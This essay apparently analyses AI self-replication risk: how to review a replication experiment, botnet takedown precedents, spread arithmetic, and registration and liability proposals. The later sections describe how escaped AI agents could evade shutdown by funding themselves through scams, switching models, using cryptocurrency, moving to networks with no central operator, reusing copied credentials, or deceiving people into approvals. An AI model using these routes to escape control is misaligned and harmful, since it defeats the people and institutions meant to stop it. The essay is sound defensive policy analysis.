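Suppose a university team wants to test whether an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters can copy itself. The team connects 20 virtual machines on an isolated network, starts the model on one, and tells it to install working copies on the rest. In the United States, this experiment would probably not need approval from a biosafety committee or an ethics board. If a biosafety committee reviewed it anyway, its usual questions would get mixed answers.

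| The committee's question | What the team could answer | Is there an agreed standard? |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the agent? | Published test results for the model | No |
| Could the work make it more dangerous? | Not if the team neither retrains the model nor improves its software | No |
| What containment does it need? | An isolated network | Partly: isolation is normal, but its strictness varies |
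| Are the staff and facilities suitable? | Experience in network security | No |
| Could it spread outside? | Possibly, if it found enough suitable machines | No |
| How would the team stop it? | By shutting down the machines from outside | Partly: the method is clear, but nobody requires a trial |
| Whom would the team tell about an escape? | The university and the owners of affected machines | Partly: no single body receives all reports |
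| What would the team publish? | Results, with the code on request | Partly: some conferences require an ethics section |

The committee would have most trouble judging whether the system could spread outside. In Palisade's tests, a model of this size copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts. If each copy could find 20 suitable machines and kept that success rate, R would be 0.33 × 20, or 6.6. With only two machines, R would be 0.66 and the outbreak would die out. Without measurements from real networks, the cautious choice would be to assume R could be above 1.

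The model's weights are already public, so a leaked copy would add almost no risk. The danger would come from a running agent that had both the instruction and the software to spread. The committee could therefore focus on the software and ask for the simplest version that would answer the team's research question.

The reviewers could reasonably approve the experiment with conditions. Someone outside the team would check that no machine could reach the Internet, including through wireless connections or shared university services. The researchers would then test the isolation and the emergency stop with a harmless program. They would limit the number of copies and the length of each run, have someone watch the network throughout, and erase the machines afterwards. A stronger model, new tools or any attempt to make the system spread more effectively would need fresh approval.

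Most biosafety committees don't have the expertise to set these conditions. A university could set up a separate panel with specialists in network security and AI testing. Like a biosafety committee, the panel would include members from outside the institution and have the power to refuse approval. The university could do this under its own rules, since a few days' delay for review would do little harm compared with an escape. A private company could set up the same kind of panel, but without a law it could also ignore the panel's decision.

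## Which software-security norms transfer, and who could stop copies that got loose?

Review panels and isolated networks make an escape less likely, but they cannot stop copies that have already escaped. That would be up to the people who already deal with worms and botnets, including software companies, computer emergency response teams, hosting firms and the police. Most of their methods depend on repairing the flaw that a program uses or seizing the servers that control it, and neither may be possible with an AI system that spreads by itself.

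### Disclosure when nobody can issue a repair

Coordinated disclosure works when someone is responsible for the flawed software. Zhang and colleagues could usefully report their text worm to OpenClaw's developers, who could change the program's default settings.

A model's ability to copy itself is harder to repair than a software flaw because it comes from general skills. A company that serves the model from its own computers can retrain it, block the accounts involved or switch it off for everyone. The company can also search its records for similar cases, as Anthropic did after its models' break-ins. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw the download page and release a safer version, but files already downloaded will keep working.

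Researchers who find that an open-weight model is good at copying itself to other machines could still warn device makers, hosting firms and response teams. But the usual 90-day disclosure deadline is meant to give a company time to write a fix. If no fix is coming, the delay before publication should depend on how long defenders need to prepare. Telling the developer before the model's release would be better, because the weights could still be withheld.

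| Norm | What it assumes | Model served by a company | Open-weight copies on other people's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Somebody can fix the flaw | Works | Works for flaws in the host or the agent software, but not for the model's abilities |
| Patching | Owners install repairs | Helps | Helps, by leaving fewer machines to enter |
| Secure defaults | The device's maker wants it to be secure | Helps a little | Helps on new devices from honest makers |
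| Emergency response teams | Teams can recognize the program and reach the owners | Works, with the company's records | Works partly, since copies may behave differently |
| Botnet takedowns | A few servers control the copies | Works | Works only if the copies share a server |
| No repair worms | Safer remedies exist | Still applies | Still applies, but the other remedies are weaker |

Patching still helps against an AI-driven worm that can try other flaws, because each patch leaves fewer machines it can enter and so lowers its reproduction number, R. If R were 6.6, defenders would have to secure about 85 per cent of the suitable machines to bring it below 1. Owners have rarely patched machines fast enough to do that. WannaCry spread even though Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw it used about two months earlier.

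### Rules for household devices

Cheap televisions and TV boxes are possible hosts for small models, and recent laws are meant to make such devices harder to break into. Since April 2024, Britain has banned makers of connected consumer products from using the same default password on every unit. Makers must also give people a way to report flaws and state how long they will provide security updates, although the law sets no minimum period.

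From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires new products to be secure by default and protect against unauthorized access, and most must get security updates for at least five years. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. A model's ability to copy itself is probably not a flaw in the Act's sense, so manufacturers would not have to report it.

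The British ban may not apply to interfaces that need no login, like those on the simulated devices in Anthropic's experiment. The EU rule on unauthorized access should apply to them, but it will take years to have much effect. If owners replaced a fifth of their old devices each year, about three-fifths would still be in use at the end of 2029.

Both laws work better on careless manufacturers than on dishonest ones. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) describes XCPE, a botnet of TV boxes that Google and its partners broke up in November. Google concluded that the boxes' Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malware before selling them and had then sold criminals access to them. Google cut its ties with the company and took legal action against the domains and servers that controlled the botnet. Police also took part, according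 to *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026).

Well-known shops can sell suspect devices too. Krebs (2025), in *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?*, found a box called Superbox for sale through Best Buy and Walmart for around $400. Security experts warned that the box required software that relayed strangers' Internet traffic through the owner's connection. The British and EU laws also place duties on importers and retailers, so regulators can penalize them when they can't reach the manufacturer.

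### Taking down Emotet and BadBox

Emotet was a malicious program that spread mainly through email attachments and let other criminals install their own software on the machines it infected. Police identified about 1.6 million computers that it appeared to have infected between April 2020 and January 2021.

That January, authorities in eight countries took control of Emotet's network, which used several hundred servers. According to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated the operation. Each country's police and prosecutors acted under their own criminal law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how foreign police replaced the malware on servers in their own jurisdictions with a harmless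 file. Infected computers fetched this file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals.

The file left other malware in place. Krebs (2021) warned that cleaning up would be far more complicated and that owners might have to completely rebuild some computers. Emergency response teams helped notify victims, and the FBI alerted hosting companies in the United States and authorities in more than 50 other countries.

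The police operation against Emotet followed a two-year investigation, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). In April, about three months after seizing the servers, police had the infected computers uninstall the malware. Emotet was back by mid-November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reported that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing new versions on computers it already controlled. Microsoft and US Cyber Command had each tried to disrupt TrickBot in October 2020. A year after its return, Emotet was again sending hundreds of thousands of attacks a day, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus*.

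In the BadBox case, a private company, Google, took the lead. Its *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes a network of more than 10 million devices, many of them TV boxes, that ran Android software without Google's security protections. The operators of BadBox 2.0 had changed their targets and tactics after the first BadBox was disrupted in 2023, according to Claremont Graduate University (2025).

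Google filed a civil suit against the operators of the Badbox botnet in a New York federal court in May 2025. TorrentFreak reported that the company won a temporary restraining order on 30 May and a preliminary injunction on 1 July. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Google Sues the Badbox Botnet Operators*, described the company as stepping into "a regulatory void left by governments".

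The BadBox 2.0 network apparently survived in some form. In January 2026, Krebs (2026) reported that Google and the FBI were still looking for the people behind it. The criminals running another botnet, Kimwolf, had shared a screenshot suggesting they had got into BadBox 2.0's control panel. Later that year, Google worked with the FBI and the network company Lumen against Popa, a botnet that had used millions of TV boxes to relay traffic for about four years.

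In each case, investigators targeted the servers that controlled the infected machines, and this worked at least for a time. Emotet came back because people rebuilt it. An AI replicator without human operators might have nobody to rebuild it, but any surviving copy could start the spread again. If a takedown removed 99 per cent of the copies and the rest kept doubling every three days, the outbreak would return to its old size in about 20 days.

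### Cleaning machines without a repair worm

Police have found a lawful way to do some of what repair worms like Welchia attempted. In 2023 the FBI took over communications for Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers. Courthouse News reported that the agency then used a search warrant to have infected computers download an uninstaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* lists six other countries that took part in the operation.

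The uninstaller did not copy itself and went only to computers that were already contacting the FBI's servers, so it avoided Welchia's mistake of searching the whole Internet for machines to enter. But police could send it only because the infected computers received commands from a central source. An AI worm whose copies make their own decisions might not accept commands from anyone.

Police could then ask a court for permission to enter the machines directly. The FBI did this in April 2021 to delete malicious files from hundreds of American email servers. Doing the same for a million televisions in dozens of countries, each with its own law, would be much harder. American rules let a judge authorize remote searches across many districts in certain hacking investigations. But the crimes covered by those rules involve intent, which may be absent if a model escaped from a test by accident.

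An AI-driven repair worm would be an even worse idea than Welchia, because its author could not know beforehand what it would do on each machine. The difficulties described above could still make one tempting, so governments would do better to decide in advance who may clean an infected device and under what conditions.

### How quickly responders would have to act

If the number of copies doubles every *d* days and responders take *t* days to act, the number grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) before they act. With a three-day doubling time and a 14-day response, 1,000 copies would become about 25,000.

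| Time before action | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 7 days | Doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 25 times | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 32 days (the gap between Google's two court orders) | 1,600 times | 24 times | 2.1 times |
| 45 days (CERT/CC's normal disclosure period) | 33,000 times | 86 times | 2.8 times |
| 90 days (Project Zero's) | 1 billion times | 7,400 times | 8 times |

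A real outbreak would run out of suitable machines long before it grew a billionfold. But the table shows that a timetable designed for one company to make one repair could be far too slow for a spreading program. It also shows how much responders would gain by slowing the copying, even if they could not stop it.

A single fast response might not be enough, because new copies would keep appearing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that could pay for their own computing and copy themselves. According to the paper, such agents survive if new copies start up faster than existing ones can be removed.

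The doubling time gives a rough target for removal. If copies double every three days when nobody is removing them, each makes about 0.23 new copies a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3). If a copy lasts *L* days on average before someone removes it, then:

R = 0.23*L*

R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is below 1 only if copies last less than about 4.3 days. If they last 14 days, R is about 3.2 and the outbreak keeps growing, even though responders eventually find every copy. This assumes that copies reproduce at a steady rate and never run out of machines to spread to.

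### Who could cut off a copy

Some AI replicators would depend on a company that could stop them. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, discusses agents that consist of a few text files and use a model on a company's servers. The files take up about 50 kilobytes, so an agent could copy them to a new server in about a second. But the copy would be useless if the company refused its requests.

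The essay also suggests that hosting firms could close the agents' servers, payment companies could freeze their money, and security specialists could use flaws in the agent software to shut them down. The agents might get around all of these measures by switching to a different model, using cryptocurrency or moving to a network with no central operator. According to the essay, shutdown would therefore range from simple to very difficult, and would be hardest for an agent that runs an open-weight model on such a network.

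Model companies and hosting firms would also have to distinguish an escaped agent from one working for a customer, although both might make the same kinds of requests. Blocking every suspicious agent would cut off legitimate users, so a company could start with those that open new accounts or servers without any sign of their owner's approval.

Copies of an open-weight model might also share a weak point. If each new copy fetched the model from the same public download site, the site's operator could block the requests. Copies that passed the model directly from machine to machine would not have this weakness.

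In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort AI agents by how much governance they share. One organization can stop all the agents it runs. Several organizations can agree on shared rules, but none can stop the others' agents on its own. On the open Internet, no central authority governs the agents. A replicator could move between these settings within hours, so a developer that sees a copy leave its network should warn hosting firms and response teams immediately, while few copies exist.

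### Whether loose copies would last

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that had published early replication tests, examined how AI agents might build up a large population outside human control. It found no decisive barrier for sufficiently capable agents. They might, for example, raise money through scams and spread their computing across sites that the authorities would struggle to find. In May 2026 Jeffrey Ladish, who leads Palisade Research, said the world was fast approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" (quoted in Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*).

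Several security experts disagreed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported that they expected moving large model files to create suspicious traffic, as O'Reilly did with the Toronto worm. One of them, Watkins, said a model as powerful as Claude Mythos currently needed too much computing power to replicate itself. Watkins was more worried about human attackers using AI.

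The experts are probably right about the largest models. Their argument is weaker for small models, especially in homes, where few people watch their network traffic. Popa ran on TV boxes for four years, which suggests that owners can overlook a lot of activity on their devices. But Popa needed little computing power, whereas a box running part of a language model might slow down enough that its owner unplugs it.

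The need to earn money could also limit agents that rent their computers, though not worms that run on stolen ones. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which even the best agents completed only 2.5 per cent of realistic freelance projects to a professional standard, though current agents may do considerably better. They also mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a system that can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous operation. These figures come from different systems, but they suggest that an agent might come close to covering its costs.

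Anthropic expects replicators on household devices to spread slowly. It recommends making systems harder to break into, but also preparing "to deal with a world where [replicators] are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

Even if copies spread slowly, a few thousand might remain on neglected devices for years while doing little damage, as old computer worms have. The sceptics have the better case against an imminent, unstoppable outbreak of large models. For small models, Anthropic's advice is sensible even if the danger is modest, because better device security and faster cooperation would also help against ordinary botnets. *Personality self-replicators* adds a reason to act early: agents defined by text files could change as they spread, and selection would favour the versions best at surviving.

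### Registering agents and holding someone liable

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering each AI system to an identified person or organization, which could help an investigator who found an unfamiliar agent on a server learn whose it was. Software would check an agent's legal authority whenever the agent acted, and a "legal kill switch" could withdraw that authority. Their definition of an AI agent includes agents created by other agents, even those that are copies of their creators.

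An escaped agent would not register itself, but registration could still hinder it if banks, shops and hosting firms refused to deal with unregistered agents. An exact copy could carry the original's digital credentials and appear to be registered, so the registry would need to detect when the same credentials were in use in two places. Neither measure would stop a worm that ran entirely on hijacked machines.

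Registration would also help courts decide whom to hold liable. Blycha and colleagues argue that people who deploy agents can no longer call harm from those agents unforeseeable, since published incidents have shown agents exceeding their instructions. They leave open whether deployers should face strict liability, which would make them pay for harm without proof of fault. They warn that it could discourage companies from using agents at all unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

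Some discouragement would be useful if it made companies limit their agents' ability to copy themselves. A fair rule could make a deployer responsible for every copy its agent made, including copies of copies, unless somebody else had deliberately changed them. That rule would be simple to apply to a known company but would do nothing about a person who released a worm anonymously. It would be unfair to make the owner of an infected television pay instead.

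Developers of open-weight models are easier to find. They could be held liable for releasing a model without testing how well it could replicate, or for ignoring the results. If they were liable for everything anyone did with their models, few would release any. Existing law may already apply to some failures during development. Blycha and colleagues mention a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety.

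Checks on who buys computing power would apply before a copy starts running. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. It was also aimed at large training runs, but a small trained model can run on a single rented processor.

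Thoroughly checking every server rental would be expensive and intrusive. Hosting firms could instead require a person's approval when an automated customer opens its first account, and again when it rapidly adds servers. In 2025 AISI found that AI models were still bad at passing identity checks, so requiring approval would have stopped many of them. Hosting firms would need to retest their checks as models improved, and agents could still try to recruit a person to approve the purchase or deceive someone into approving it.
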